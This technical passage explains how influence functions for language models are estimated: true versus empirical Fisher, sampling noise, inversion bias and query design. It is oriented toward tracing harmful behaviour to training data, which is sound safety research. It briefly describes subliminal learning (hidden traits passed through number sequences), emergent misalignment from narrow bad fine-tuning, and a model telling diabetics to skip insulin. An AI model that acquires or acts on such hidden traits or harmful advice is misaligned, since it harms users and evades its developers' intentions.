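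The terminology can mislead readers because it differs between fields. Kunstner and colleagues point out that statisticians often use "empirical Fisher" for a matrix that takes contexts from the data and averages over outputs under the model, which machine-learning papers simply call the Fisher.

### What the empirical Fisher measures

Suppose the model predicts the probabilities p but the outputs come from another distribution q. The average outer product of the gradients with respect to the logits is then

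Cov(q) + (p − q)(p − q)ᵀ,

where Cov(q) is the covariance of one-hot outputs drawn from q. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, derive this for outputs that come from a modified copy of the model, but the algebra is the same when they come from the data. With evenly split data, the example gives 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. With data that always show A, it gives 0 + 0.01. So the empirical Fisher replaces the model's uncertainty with that of the data and adds the square of the model's error. More data will not bring it closer to 0.09 unless the data's distribution happens to match the model's.

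The gap between the true and empirical Fisher grows as the model becomes confident and correct. If A always follows and the model gives it probability 0.99, the true Fisher is 0.0099 and the empirical Fisher is 0.0001, which is 99 times too small. An inverse would then make this direction look 99 times flatter than it is. The contrast is starker in least-squares regression, where Kunstner and colleagues show that the empirical Fisher goes to zero as the model fits its data, while the true Fisher approaches the Hessian.

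The empirical Fisher is itself a generalized Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN), as its defenders sometimes point out, but Kunstner and colleagues object that this version loses the error guarantee. A GGN splits the loss into an outer function, whose curvature it keeps, and an inner function, which it treats as linear. The usual split puts the logits inside and the softmax outside. The empirical Fisher results from putting everything up to the probability b of the observed token inside and only the negative logarithm outside. The part this split discards carries a weight of 1/b, which is never less than 1, so it need not vanish no matter how well the model predicts. When the data always show A, the true curvature is 0.09, of which the empirical Fisher keeps 0.01 and drops 0.08.

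Another defence of the empirical Fisher is that it agrees with the true Fisher near a minimum of the loss. This holds if some setting of the parameters reproduces the true distribution and there is enough data, relative to the model's capacity, to find it. Kunstner and colleagues built small logistic regressions that could not reproduce the true distribution, and the empirical Fisher was badly wrong even at the minimum. Those models still classified at least 85% of cases correctly, against 73% for the one that could reproduce it, so good accuracy doesn't show that the empirical Fisher is safe to use. Large networks tend to have too little data for their capacity instead, because they can fit their training set almost perfectly. Pretraining on a corpus too large to memorise probably comes closer to meeting the conditions than fine-tuning for several passes over a few thousand examples.

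Sampling a single token from the model for each example gives an unbiased estimate of the Fisher matrix, and its gradient takes as much compute as the gradient for the real token, so compute is a weaker reason to avoid sampling than it may seem. Kunstner and colleagues suspect that people avoid the true Fisher mainly because software libraries make it inconvenient. Influence pipelines do have some reason to use the empirical Fisher, since they already compute gradients on the real text and can build it from them with little extra computation.

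The best argument for the empirical Fisher is that it measures gradient noise. It equals the covariance of the individual training gradients plus the outer product of their mean. An optimiser can use that to take smaller steps in noisy directions, which Kunstner and colleagues suggest may explain why methods based on the empirical Fisher work in practice. This doesn't help an influence score much, because calculating the score requires curvature.

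The true Fisher mostly outperformed the empirical Fisher in a comparison on compressing language models. Kalle and colleagues replaced the weight matrices of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by products of smaller matrices, using a curvature matrix to decide which directions to keep. An unbiased estimate of the true Fisher gave lower perplexity, meaning better text prediction, than an existing method based on the empirical Fisher in 14 of 18 comparisons. The biggest gains were on Llama 3-8B. With 30% of the parameters in the compressed layers removed, its perplexity on a web-text corpus was 103 with the true Fisher and 151 with the empirical one. On Mistral-7B at the same compression, the empirical Fisher did better on Wikipedia text, with 9.3 against 10.3. These results are only moderate evidence about influence scores, because the two methods also gather their statistics differently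 and the experiments tested compression rather than attribution.

### How noisy sampled estimates are

Drawing outputs from the model removes the bias but leaves variance. Soen and Sun (2021), in *On the Variance of the Fisher Information for Deep Learning*, derive that variance in closed form. With N independent draws in one context, it falls as 1/N, and its size depends on the fourth central moment of the outputs, which is large when rare outputs lie far from the average. For a single parameter with gradient g, the formula reduces to

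Var(F̂) = (E[g⁴] − F²) / N.

In the example, the variance is (0.0657 − 0.0081)/N = 0.0576/N, so reducing the standard deviation to a tenth of the true value takes about 710 draws.

Rare tokens need many more draws. If B has a small probability q, the variance divided by F² is roughly 1/(qN). When q is 0.001, reducing the standard deviation to 10% of F takes about 100,000 draws. This matters for safety work because the behaviour of interest is often unlikely. Suppose a direction in the parameters only changes the probability of one rare harmful token. Most samples would not include that token, and the estimated curvature in that direction would be close to zero.

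The noise also affects rankings that don't require inverting the Fisher matrix. If 100 features all have a true score of 0.09 and each is scored with one independent draw, about ten will score 0.81, nine times their true score, and rank at the top. Although each score is an unbiased estimate, the scores of features selected for ranking highest are biased upward.

Soen and Sun also study an estimator that averages second derivatives of the log-probability instead of squared gradients. In the two-token example it has no variance, because the second derivative with respect to a logit is −0.09 whichever token is sampled. In a deep network, its variance comes from the curvature of the map from parameters to logits. The estimator also takes a lot of computation, can give negative values on the diagonal, and is not valid for networks with ReLU activations, which have a kink at zero. The squared-gradient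 form is still the usual choice for large models.

In their later paper on diagonal entries, Soen and Sun separate the variance due to sampling contexts from the variance due to sampling outputs. With M contexts and R draws in each, the total has the form

V_context/M + V_output/(MR).

Drawing more outputs per context reduces only the output term. So if the number of backward passes MR is fixed, it is better to use many contexts with one draw each. Repeated draws still make sense when contexts are scarce or the forward pass takes a large share of the compute. For classification, Soen and Sun's bounds on the moments of the outputs shrink as the model becomes more confident. But the true Fisher shrinks too, and in the example the relative error grows.

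### Inverting a noisy matrix creates bias

Inverting a sampled estimate of the Fisher matrix also biases influence scores. In the two-token example, the true inverse is 1/0.09 ≈ 11.1. The inverse of a one-draw estimate is 100 nine times in ten and 1.2 otherwise, so it averages about 90, roughly eight times the true value. This happens because 1/x rises more when x falls below its mean than it drops when x rises above its mean by the same amount.

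Pooling the draws before inverting helps. The average inverse is about 41 with ten draws and 12.0 with a hundred. With ten draws there is still a 35% chance that B never appears, and then the inverse is 100 again. Inverting each draw separately and averaging the results doesn't help at all, since the average stays near 90 however many there are. For a single parameter and many draws,

E[1/F̂] ≈ (1/F) × (1 + Var(F̂)/F²),

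so the relative bias of the inverse is about the squared relative error of the estimate.

For several parameters there is an exact result when the gradients are Gaussian. Let n independent gradients have mean zero and covariance F, let d be the number of parameters, and let F̂ be the average outer product. Then

E[F̂⁻¹] = n/(n − d − 1) × F⁻¹, for n > d + 1.

The same factor arises when a Gaussian random projection compresses a matrix. If n is smaller than d, the estimate has zero curvature in some directions and has no inverse without damping. Damping also limits the inflation. Adding 0.01 to the one-draw estimates lowers their average inverse from 90 to 45, while the inverse of the true value with the same damping is 10.

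Real gradients can cause more inflation than Gaussian ones. With one parameter and 100 draws, the Gaussian formula predicts 2% inflation, but the two-token example has 8%, because B is sampled only occasionally and its gradient is far larger than the rest. Although the Gaussian inflation is uniform on average, any particular F̂ has errors that vary across directions, and the same errors affect every training example.

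Chen and colleagues observed inversion amplifying noise in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They were studying subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher's unrelated outputs, such as lists of numbers. As the trait, they added a known vector to the teacher's internal activations, and the student had to recover it. Training on the teacher's text pulls the student towards F times the vector, so recovering the vector itself amounts to inverting F. Gradient descent does this gradually, starting with the directions of high curvature.

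The student recovered the vector almost exactly from a few hundred number sequences when it trained on the teacher's full output probabilities, but fell well short even with tens of thousands when it trained on sampled tokens. According to the paper's analysis, sampling N tokens adds noise with variance λ/N in a direction with curvature λ. Inverting the Fisher matrix divides that noise by λ, so its variance becomes 1/(Nλ). With 10,000 tokens, lowering the curvature from 1 to 0.0001 raises this variance from 0.0001 to 1.

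The prediction held when the amount of data varied. With 500 sequences, the recovery error reached its minimum after 100 training steps, then rose as the inversion went further into the flat directions. Each time the data doubled, the minimum came later, at 190, 330, 560 and then 880 steps. Only the gradient was noisy here, whereas in an influence score the matrix is noisy too, so the result supports the general mechanism but doesn't measure its effect on influence scores. It does suggest that sampled estimates are least reliable in flat directions.

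### Tokens after real text and whole texts from the model

A language model makes a prediction at each position in a text, so "drawing outputs from the model" can mean two things. One is to draw a token at each position while keeping the real text as the context. The other is to generate the whole text from the model, so that each drawn token becomes part of the context for the ones after it.

Sampling the model's predictions on real texts estimates a different matrix from sampling whole texts from the model. Suppose the model's second prediction has probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 if the text begins with A, and 0.5 and 0.5 if it begins with B. The Fisher values are 0.09 and 0.25. If real texts begin with A and B equally often, the second position contributes 0.17 on average. If the model generates the texts and begins with A nine times in ten, the average contribution is 0.106.

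Sampling each next token from the model, with real text as the context, estimates the GGN of the training loss, which influence scores need. The sampled token serves as the label in the gradient computation, and it is correct to use it even when it differs from the token that follows in the input. Sampling whole texts from the model instead estimates the curvature of the KL divergence between distributions over entire texts. This is useful for questions such as how much a change to the model would alter the text it generates on its own.

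In either case, it would be convenient to add up the gradients of all positions and square the sum, since that takes only one backward pass. With gₜ for the gradient at position t, the result is

(Σₜ gₜ)(Σₜ gₜ)ᵀ = Σₜ gₜgₜᵀ + Σₜ≠ᵤ gₜgᵤᵀ.

The Fisher matrix contains only the first sum. The second contains the cross terms between positions, which average to zero when the tokens are sampled from the model. In the two-token example, the average gradient under the model's own probabilities is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. If the tokens are drawn independently after real text, the average of gₜgᵤᵀ is the product of two averages, both zero. If the model generates the whole text, the draws are no longer independent, but the later gradient still averages to zero once the earlier token is fixed, so the product does too.

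Tokens from the data don't have this property, because the model's errors can point the same way at many positions. In an extreme case, the model makes the same prediction at all 2,048 positions of a text, giving A a probability of 0.9, and A follows every time. Squaring each gradient separately gives 2,048 × 0.01 ≈ 20, against a true value of 2,048 × 0.09 ≈ 184. Squaring the sum gives 2,048² × 0.01 ≈ 42,000. The empirical Fisher is therefore nine times too small when computed token by token and more than 200 times too large when computed on the whole text. The errors in real text partly cancel, but a paper that uses the empirical Fisher should still state whether it was computed per token or on the whole text.

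The cross terms add noise even when they average to zero. If the tokens in this 2,048-position text are sampled from the model, squaring each position's gradient and then summing gives an estimate with a relative standard deviation of about 6%. Summing the gradients first and then squaring raises that to about 140%, roughly the same as for the square of a single Gaussian gradient. With the squared sum, a long text therefore counts as about one draw, rather than two thousand, for a parameter that all positions share in this way.

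It is also easy to get the matrix's scale wrong. Training code often averages the loss over tokens instead of summing it. Squaring the gradient of an average over T tokens gives a matrix T times smaller than the curvature of that average loss, so a fixed amount of damping would have far more effect than intended. Chen and colleagues avoid this by dividing the summed gradient by the square root of T.

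### An unbiased estimator that covers later tokens

Changing an activation at one position can affect the predictions at every later position. Kalle and colleagues include all of these effects in their estimator, which works on real texts as follows:

1. Run the model on a text and record its probabilities at every position.
2. Draw one token at each position from those probabilities.
3. Form the gradient of each drawn token's log-probability with respect to the last hidden state, and send all of these back through the network in a single backward pass.
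4. At each position of the layer being studied, take the outer product of the gradient that arrives there.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 K times for each text and average.

The gradient at a position is a sum over all later predictions. The draws are independent and each has mean zero, so the cross terms cancel on average. Kalle and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for any K, and its sampling variance falls as 1/K. They use K = 64, so each text needs 64 backward passes instead of 66 million.

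They contrast this with IO-SVD, which uses two shortcuts to reduce the computation needed for the same matrix. It counts only the effect of a position on its own prediction, and it keeps only the most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Both shortcuts introduce errors that more data doesn't remove. In the two-token example, keeping only the top token would give A a probability of 1 and a Fisher value of 0 instead of 0.09. Removing the shortcuts helped on Llama 3-8B at both levels of compression. But on Mistral-7B with 30% of the parameters removed, it raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 8.8 to 10.3, so a less biased matrix doesn't improve results on every task.

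The check against an exact reference is limited. Kalle and colleagues compressed Pythia-410m, a model small enough for the exact computation, using both the exact matrix and their estimate. Perplexity was 23.4 with the exact matrix and 23.6 with the estimate at the mildest compression, and 29.0 and 29.6 at the strongest. The matrix they tested is related to the Fisher matrix but weights all changes in the logits equally, and its estimator uses random signs instead of tokens drawn from the model. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the Fisher estimator is unbiased, and that claim rests on the proof. The experiment also compared perplexities, not the matrices or their inverses, and influence scores are more sensitive to errors in directions of low curvature.

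### What existing pipelines use

A method's name often doesn't reveal which estimator it uses. K-FAC, the layer-by-layer approximation behind many influence pipelines, originally used tokens sampled from the model. Kunstner and colleagues note that others have reimplemented it with the empirical Fisher, and they list the paper that introduced EK-FAC among those that made this substitution. But the influence scores that linked the shutdown dialogue to the story about Hal used EK-FAC with tokens sampled from the model after real text. Heo and colleagues also sample from the model, while *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* uses the empirical Fisher.

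Sample sizes vary just as widely:

| Work | Outputs | Data used for the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* | from the data | 32 examples |
| Kalle and colleagues | from the model | 256 texts of 2,048 tokens, 64 draws per position |
| Chen and colleagues | from the model | 30,000 contexts, 4 draws each |

The number of draws needed depends on the size of the matrix. Chen and colleagues estimate a matrix for a vector with 3,584 entries. If their 120,000 draws were independent and Gaussian, the inverse would be about 3% too large. The matrix in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* is built from 32 gradients, so it has curvature in at most 32 directions, and damping determines the inverse in all the others. That explains why the inverse barely changed the query gradient. Estimating a full matrix for one large layer would take millions of draws, which is one reason practitioners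 impose a structure with fewer unknowns.

Sharma, Muralidhar and colleagues (2024), in *Information Guided Regularization for Fine-tuning Language Models*, tested how much text a diagonal estimate needs. They computed the empirical Fisher of BERT, an older language model, on a Wikipedia corpus and on random fractions of it. Among the 5% of parameters with the highest scores, the estimate from 1% of the corpus had an average correlation of 0.92 with the full estimate. They conclude that 1 to 5% of the data is enough. Among the top 0.25% of parameters, however, the correlation fell to 0.84 with 1% of the corpus and 0.29 with 0.1%. These comparisons measure only variance, because the full-corpus estimate was itself an empirical Fisher, and a small sample could reproduce it closely and share its bias.

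The choice of text matters as well as the amount. In the compression experiments, Kalle and colleagues estimated the Fisher matrix on Wikipedia text and compared it with the matrix that weights all logits equally. The Fisher version usually did better on Wikipedia text, but it did worse on both other corpora in all six settings, and perplexity worsened most on newspaper text. A Fisher matrix describes the model's sensitivity in the contexts used to estimate it, so one estimated on encyclopedia articles may be a poor guide to the model's behavior in a dialogue about being shut down.

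### Finite-sample bounds for influence estimates

There are also bounds on the error of an influence estimate as a whole. Fisher, Liu and colleagues, in *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics*, compare the influence of an example z on parameters fitted to n training examples, Iₙ(z), with its influence in the limit of infinite data, I(z). With probability at least 1 − δ, and for large enough n, the squared error is at most

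C × p⋆² × log³(p/δ) / (μn).

Here p is the number of parameters, μ is the smallest curvature in any direction, and C collects constants from the assumptions. The norm used to measure the error gives more weight to directions of high curvature. p⋆ is the trace of H⁻¹G, where H is the Hessian and G is the covariance of the training gradients, both in the infinite-data limit. The empirical Fisher also estimates G at the minimum, so its mismatch with the true curvature is a factor in this error too. If the model can reproduce the true distribution exactly, H and G are equal and p⋆ equals p. Otherwise p⋆ can be much smaller or much larger than p.

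The proof assumes a convex loss with a unique minimum, a Hessian that changes slowly, and gradients without heavy tails. At least the first assumption fails for language models. Even if the bound applied, p⋆² would be about 6 × 10¹⁹ for a model with 8 billion parameters that matched its data perfectly, and near-zero curvature in flat directions would make the bound even looser. The bound could be useful only if G were concentrated in far fewer directions than H.

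The bound also addresses a slightly different problem from the one in most attribution studies. Researchers explaining a particular trained model need Iₙ(z), the influence given the actual training set, so it doesn't matter to them that another training set would have given a different value. The sampling error matters when they estimate the curvature from a small part of the training data, as nearly all large pipelines do.

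Fisher and colleagues extend the result to estimates that use an approximate solver for the inverse. The total error is then bounded by a multiple of the solver's error plus the sampling term above. Once the solver's error is well below the sampling error, extra iterations barely help, so the computation is better used on more data.

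## Choosing and sampling the behaviour to be explained

To compute an influence score, a researcher first has to write the behaviour as a differentiable function of the model's parameters. This is easy for the loss on one text, but harder for a behaviour like "this model gives dangerous medical advice", which is a tendency across many prompts and possible answers. Any one answer is a sample of that tendency, and an average over several answers is an estimate with its own bias and variance.

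Suppose a fine-tuned model sometimes tells people with diabetes to skip their insulin. For a prompt x, the query could be any of these:

- the loss on one harmful answer y, −log p(y | x)
- a contrast between a bad answer and a good one, log p(y_bad | x) − log p(y_good | x)
- the expected score from a judge, Σ p(y | x) r(y), where the sum runs over all possible answers and r(y) is another model's rating of how harmful y is
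- the activation of a concept direction, vᵀa(x), where a(x) is the model's internal activation at one layer and v is a direction associated with harmful advice.

Training documents that promote the behaviour get positive scores when the query is the loss and negative scores when it is any of the other queries in the list.

### One answer, or a contrast between two

The loss on an answer covers all of its tokens, including those unrelated to harm. For example, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues used an answer about violent revenge as one of their queries in *Concept Influence* (2026), and that answer also mentioned identity checks and privacy. When they grouped the influential training texts by content, the top groups for ordinary influence functions concerned legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences.

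The format of an answer can matter even more than its wording. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, rewrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true/false, multiple choice and JSON. Gradients from different benchmarks in the same kind of format had a cosine similarity near 0.4 after a correction for noise, while those from the same benchmark in different kinds of format had a similarity near zero. These comparisons did not use inverse curvature, so influence functions may behave somewhat differently. Still, a researcher who poses a safety question as multiple choice should expect to retrieve multiple-choice training data.

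A contrast between a bad and a good answer cancels the effect of features they share. Suppose one training document raises the log-probability of both answers by 0.3 because it is also about diabetes, and another raises that of the bad answer by 0.2 and lowers that of the good one by 0.1. The first document ranks higher by influence on the loss of the bad answer alone, but under the contrast it scores zero and the second scores 0.3 in magnitude. Only shared features cancel, so if the bad answer is chatty and the good one is formal, the contrast also picks out chatty training text.

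The contrast also avoids a problem with confident predictions. For a single-token answer with probability p, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, compare the usual loss with the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)], which contrasts the token with all the alternatives together. The gradients are related by

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) × ∇(−log[p/(1 − p)]).

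At p = 0.99, the usual gradient is a hundred times smaller. For a single query this doesn't affect the ranking, since it scales every document's score equally. But when a researcher averages the loss over several prompts, the prompts on which the model is most sure of its harmful answer count least.

### The gradient of an expected score

A judge's score is closest to what most safety researchers want to explain, but the judge's rating of a finished text has no gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The probabilities of the texts do. Differentiating the expected score gives

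∇ Σ p(y) r(y) = Σ r(y) ∇p(y) = Σ p(y) r(y) ∇log p(y),

because ∇p = p ∇log p. The last expression is an average over answers drawn from the model, so it can be estimated by sampling n answers, scoring them and averaging r(y) ∇log p(y). This is the score-function gradient. "Score function" is the statistical name for ∇log p and has nothing to do with the judge's score.

The weights are essential because a ranking based on the unweighted average of the loss gradient over the model's own answers would reflect only sampling noise. The expected value of that average is zero, since the probabilities sum to one and therefore Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = ∇1 = 0.

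The same identity explains why centring the scores helps. Subtracting a constant b from every score changes the expectation by b times zero, so the estimate stays unbiased, but its variance can drop a lot. In the earlier example with token A at probability 0.9 and token B at 0.1, suppose the judge scores A at 50 and B at 60. The true gradient is −0.9. A single uncentred draw gives 50 × 0.1 = 5 or 60 × (−0.9) = −54, with a standard deviation of 17.7. Most of this noise comes from the 50 points that both answers share. Subtracting the mean score of 51 changes the two values to −0.1 and −8.1 and reduces the standard deviation to 2.4.

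Subtracting 59 is slightly better than subtracting the mean, because it gives −0.9 for either token and so reduces the variance to zero. The general rule comes from control variates, which are quantities with a known average that are correlated with the one being estimated. Here the control variate is ∇log p. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) gives the variance left after the best correction as 1 − ρ² times the original, where ρ is the correlation. The correlation is perfect with only two possible outputs, but it won't be for real answers. In practice people usually subtract the average score of the sample. This multiplies the expected gradient by 1 − 1/n, which doesn't change rankings, and averaging over the other n − 1 answers instead avoids the shrinkage.

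All of this requires sampling answers from the same distribution that is being differentiated. Many systems instead sample at a reduced temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely, or discard unlikely tokens. The average gradient is then no longer zero, and centring introduces a bias.

### Behaviours that rarely appear

Suppose the judge gives 1 to a harmful answer and 0 to any other, and the model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time. The chance that ten samples contain no harmful answer is 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90. Every score is then zero, so the estimated gradient and the estimated influence of every training document are also zero. If one sample is harmful, the estimated frequency is 10%, ten times too high, and the query depends mainly on that one text, with all the problems of a single-answer query. The estimator is still unbiased, because rare overestimates balance frequent zeros,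 but this doesn't make a single run accurate.

It takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at all, and nearly 10,000 to estimate its frequency to within a standard error of 10%. A ranking needs less than that, though. Writing E for the set of harmful answers and P(E) for their total probability,

∇P(E) = P(E) × (average of ∇log p over harmful answers).

P(E) multiplies every document's score equally, so a researcher who wants only the ranking doesn't need to estimate this frequency precisely. They can sample until they have, say, a hundred harmful answers and average the gradients of those answers. Kowal and colleagues do something similar when they sample answers from the fine-tuned model and average the gradients of the few that the judge rates highest. However, this method targets the most extreme answers, and how extreme they are depends on how many answers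 the researcher sampled.

Another option is importance sampling, where the researcher draws answers from a distribution q that produces the behaviour more often, for example by changing the prompt, and weights each answer by p(y)/q(y). The estimate is unbiased as long as q can produce every harmful answer that p can. For a long answer, however, the ratio is a product of hundreds of token ratios, and a few answers can get nearly all the weight.

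### Using the probabilities that sampling throws away

When a model generates a text, it computes a probability for every possible next token but uses only the token it draws. New estimators also use the other probabilities. Suppose an answer becomes harmful through one decisive token, which has probability 2% after half of the openings and zero after the other half. Ten ordinary samples usually contain no harmful answer. Averaging the probability of the decisive token over the same ten openings gives an estimate near 1%, with about a hundredth of the variance of counting harmful answers.

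Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, generalise this. A potential assigns a number to every unfinished text, for instance a guess at the final score. The final score is then the starting value plus the changes in the potential as each token arrives. Their estimator replaces each observed change with its average over all possible next tokens:

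estimate = φ(empty text) + average over samples of Σₜ E[change in φ at step t | text so far].

The estimator is unbiased for any fixed potential φ. If φ were the exact expected final score given the text so far, the variance would be zero, but computing that φ is as hard as the original problem. A bad potential can increase the variance.

How much the method helps depends on how well a potential can anticipate the outcome:

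| Quantity | Result against the standard estimator |
|---|---|
| Entropy, KL divergence and similar losses | as accurate as up to 17 times as many samples |
| Gradients of those losses | up to 89% less variance |
| Frequency of given word sequences | median of about 99% less variance at equal computation |
| Detection of a watermark in generated text | median of 36% less variance |
| Probability that a text has a given readability | median of 12% less variance |

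The readability result is probably the best guide to what to expect for a judge's scores, since readability also depends on the whole text and Re and colleagues had to learn the potential from samples. A 12% reduction is worth having when it replaces about 900,000 generations out of several million, as it did in that experiment, but it won't make a query based on ten samples reliable. None of these quantities is an influence query, and a potential for the gradient of a judge's score would have to predict a vector instead of a number.

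For KL divergence, the method reduces to an earlier estimator from Amini and colleagues, which sums the exact divergence between next-token distributions along each sampled text. Amini and colleagues presented a proof that the estimator's variance never exceeds that of ordinary sampling. Re and colleagues, who include two of the same authors, found a counterexample. Ordinary sampling had lower variance on 1.5% of the 4,096 prompts they tried.

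### Concept Influence

Kowal and colleagues replace the text in the query with a direction inside the model. The direction v can come from a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations, or from a sparse autoencoder. Their score is

I_v(z) = ∇(vᵀa(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where the gradients are taken with respect to the parameters. It estimates how training example z affects the activation of the concept on text x. The query still needs a text x, and they use the same top-rated sampled answers as for ordinary influence functions, so the sampling problems above remain.

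They then simplify the score until it no longer needs gradients:

1. Let A_x hold the derivatives of the layer's activations on x with respect to the parameters. By the chain rule, the query gradient is A_xᵀv. The training gradient is A_zᵀ∇ₐL(z), where ∇ₐL is the slope of the training loss with respect to the activations. Parameters after the layer also affect the loss, but they have no effect on the concept's activation.
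2. Replace H with the identity matrix, which gives vᵀA_x A_zᵀ∇ₐL(z).
3. Replace A_x A_zᵀ with the identity as well, which gives vᵀ∇ₐL(z). The text x has now disappeared.
4. Replace the slope with the difference between the activations on the training response y and on the response y′ that the model would have written itself. The result, vᵀ[a(y) − a(y′)], is called Projection Difference and comes from earlier work on "persona vectors". Strictly, this step also flips the sign, because training moves activations against the slope of the loss.
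5. Drop y′. This leaves vᵀa(y), called Vector Filter, which just measures how strongly the training text activates the concept.

Kowal and colleagues describe the simple scores as first-order approximations of Concept Influence, which seems too generous. The chain rule is exact, but the later steps are substitutions with no bound on their error, and the final score omits the curvature, the training loss and the query text. For example, Vector Filter would give a high score to a response that the model already produces, even though training on it would change almost nothing.

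The main tests concern emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow bad data makes it behave badly much more broadly. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B were fine-tuned on four datasets: biased opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and maths solutions with mistakes. Half the examples in each dataset were harmless. Each method ranked the examples, and the models were retrained without those at the top or the bottom of the ranking. A judge then rated each retrained model from 0 to 100 for "evil" or sycophancy.

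Removing the top-ranked examples lowered the trait substantially. Training on only the top 10–20% could make a model much more "evil" than training on the full mixture. For insecure code, Qwen scored near 1 after training on the full mixture and about ten times higher after training on the selected subset. Part of this difference is expected, because half of the full mixture is harmless and selecting by a good ranking removes that half.

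Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The simple projections did well when the training data resembled the evaluation, as the opinions and medical advice datasets did for the "evil" trait. Projection Difference was the best method for sycophancy on those two datasets. On the maths mistakes dataset, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. So the gradients that the projections discard matter most when the link between data and behaviour isn't obvious from the text, which is also when safety researchers most need attribution.

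| Method | Seconds for 1,000 training examples |
|---|---|
| Vector Filter | 57 |
| Projection Difference | 142 |
| Influence functions | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |

These times exclude computing the inverse curvature matrix, so the real gap is larger. At the same rates, a million examples would take about 16 hours with Vector Filter and nearly two weeks with either gradient method.

In a more realistic test, they filtered OpenAssistant, a public set of human-written conversations of which 2–3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of it raised the "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 and a measure of conversational ability from 38 to 67. Training on only the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest produced the same conversational ability and an "evil" score of 0.8. Vector Filter needs the least compute of the methods tested and did best here, although the whole effect is less than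 two points on a hundred-point scale.

The comparison between concept and text queries isn't quite fair, since v carries information about the trait that a single answer doesn't. The direction v is also only a proxy for the trait. If fine-tuning taught the model to give harmful advice through a mechanism that barely activates v, Concept Influence would miss the responsible data, even if it estimated the effect on v precisely. Retraining is a good check on this, because the judge rates the model's answers and not its activations.

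### Large gradients and short texts

A training document's score is a product of gradients, so a document with a very large gradient can rank highly for almost any query. Suppose one document has a gradient of length 1 and a cosine of 0.5 with the query, and another has a gradient of length 20 and a cosine of 0.05. If we ignore curvature and scale the query gradient to length 1, their scores are 0.5 and 1.0, so the barely related document ranks higher.

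A large gradient can reflect a real effect, since surprising texts do move a model more, but it also magnifies errors in influence estimates. Liu and Yang (2024), in *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data*, removed 100 training examples one at a time from a small digit classifier and found that these errors grew linearly with the gradient's length. When they traced leaked personal information in language models, the top results always contained tokens with large gradients, and retraining showed that some of these texts had almost no effect.

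The usual correction scales gradients to unit length, so the score becomes a cosine. A version called RelatIF keeps the curvature and divides the influence score by the length of H⁻¹∇L(z), which gives the effect on the query per unit of movement in the parameters. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) lists five well-known methods that use a normalised product of gradients. Kim and colleagues explain that LESS, a method for selecting fine-tuning data, uses cosines so that long answers don't dominate.

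Normalisation then favours very short texts. Suppose a text has T tokens, each with a gradient of length 1. One token's gradient matches the query exactly, and the others are unrelated to the query and to each other. If the loss is summed over tokens, the text's gradient has length √T and its cosine with the query is 1/√T. A four-token fragment therefore scores 0.5 and a 400-token article scores 0.05, although both contain the same evidence and removing either would have the same predicted effect. A list sorted by cosine can therefore fill up with headings and fragments. Averaging the loss over tokens without normalising makes the bias stronger, giving scores of 0.25 and 0.0025. Cutting the corpus into pieces of equal length before scoring would avoid most of this bias.

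Other corrections work on individual tokens. Liu and Yang give less weight to tokens with large gradients, and on one of their two privacy datasets this improved tracing accuracy by 21% to 74% over the best existing method, depending on the model. Yu and colleagues were concerned instead that the relevant tokens have gradients that are too small. They taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts, so they knew which documents were responsible for each answer. In the hardest version of one task, with 50 documents per fact and many decoys, a plain gradient product found 1% of the right documents. This rose to 30% when they counted only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens, to 35% when they replaced the training loss with negative log-odds, and to 100% when they did both.

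The fact stated in a thousand documents shows why log-odds help. The model gives the stated token a probability of 0.99, so each document's gradient is about a hundredth the size of the gradient from a text that contradicts the fact. Log-odds remove the factor 1 − p and make the gradients equal. The new score no longer estimates the effect of removing one document, but it is better at finding the group that taught the fact. It also helped on an existing benchmark of real facts, where Yu and colleagues removed the top-ranked documents and retrained. With EK-FAC influence scores, log-odds and the top-ten rule together increased the drop in factual accuracy from 30% to 46% when the most documents were removed. Most of that gain came from log-odds, since keeping only the top ten tokens changed the drop by at most six points in either direction. The best number of tokens therefore seems to depend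 on the data, and there is usually no ground truth to tune it on.

### Averaging document scores into 576 groups

Even after such corrections, the score of a single pretraining document may be too noisy to interpret. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) took this view in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, where they looked for the pretraining data behind social reasoning in OLMo3-7B, an open model whose training corpus is public. They sorted the corpus into 576 bins (24 topics by 24 formats) and sampled up to 10,000 documents from each, about 5.7 million in all. They then averaged the influence scores within each bin for four benchmarks of social reasoning, science reasoning, social-science knowledge and STEM knowledge.

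If the errors in 10,000 scores are independent, averaging cuts their standard deviation by a factor of 100. Averaging doesn't remove errors shared by every score in a bin, such as those from a noisy query gradient or a bias toward one answer format or short texts.

The averaged scores did show a clear pattern. Across the bins, scores for SocialIQA, the social-reasoning benchmark, correlated at most 0.22 with those for any other benchmark, while the other three correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.86. The highest-scoring bin for SocialIQA, literature in a customer-support format, was 16 standard deviations above the mean but scored below the mean for the other three. Matlin and colleagues describe its documents as rich in dialogue and 245 words long on average. SocialIQA asks about people's feelings and intentions, so the high score could reflect a real contribution to social reasoning.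 It could also reflect a similarity of style, because gradients depend strongly on a text's form.

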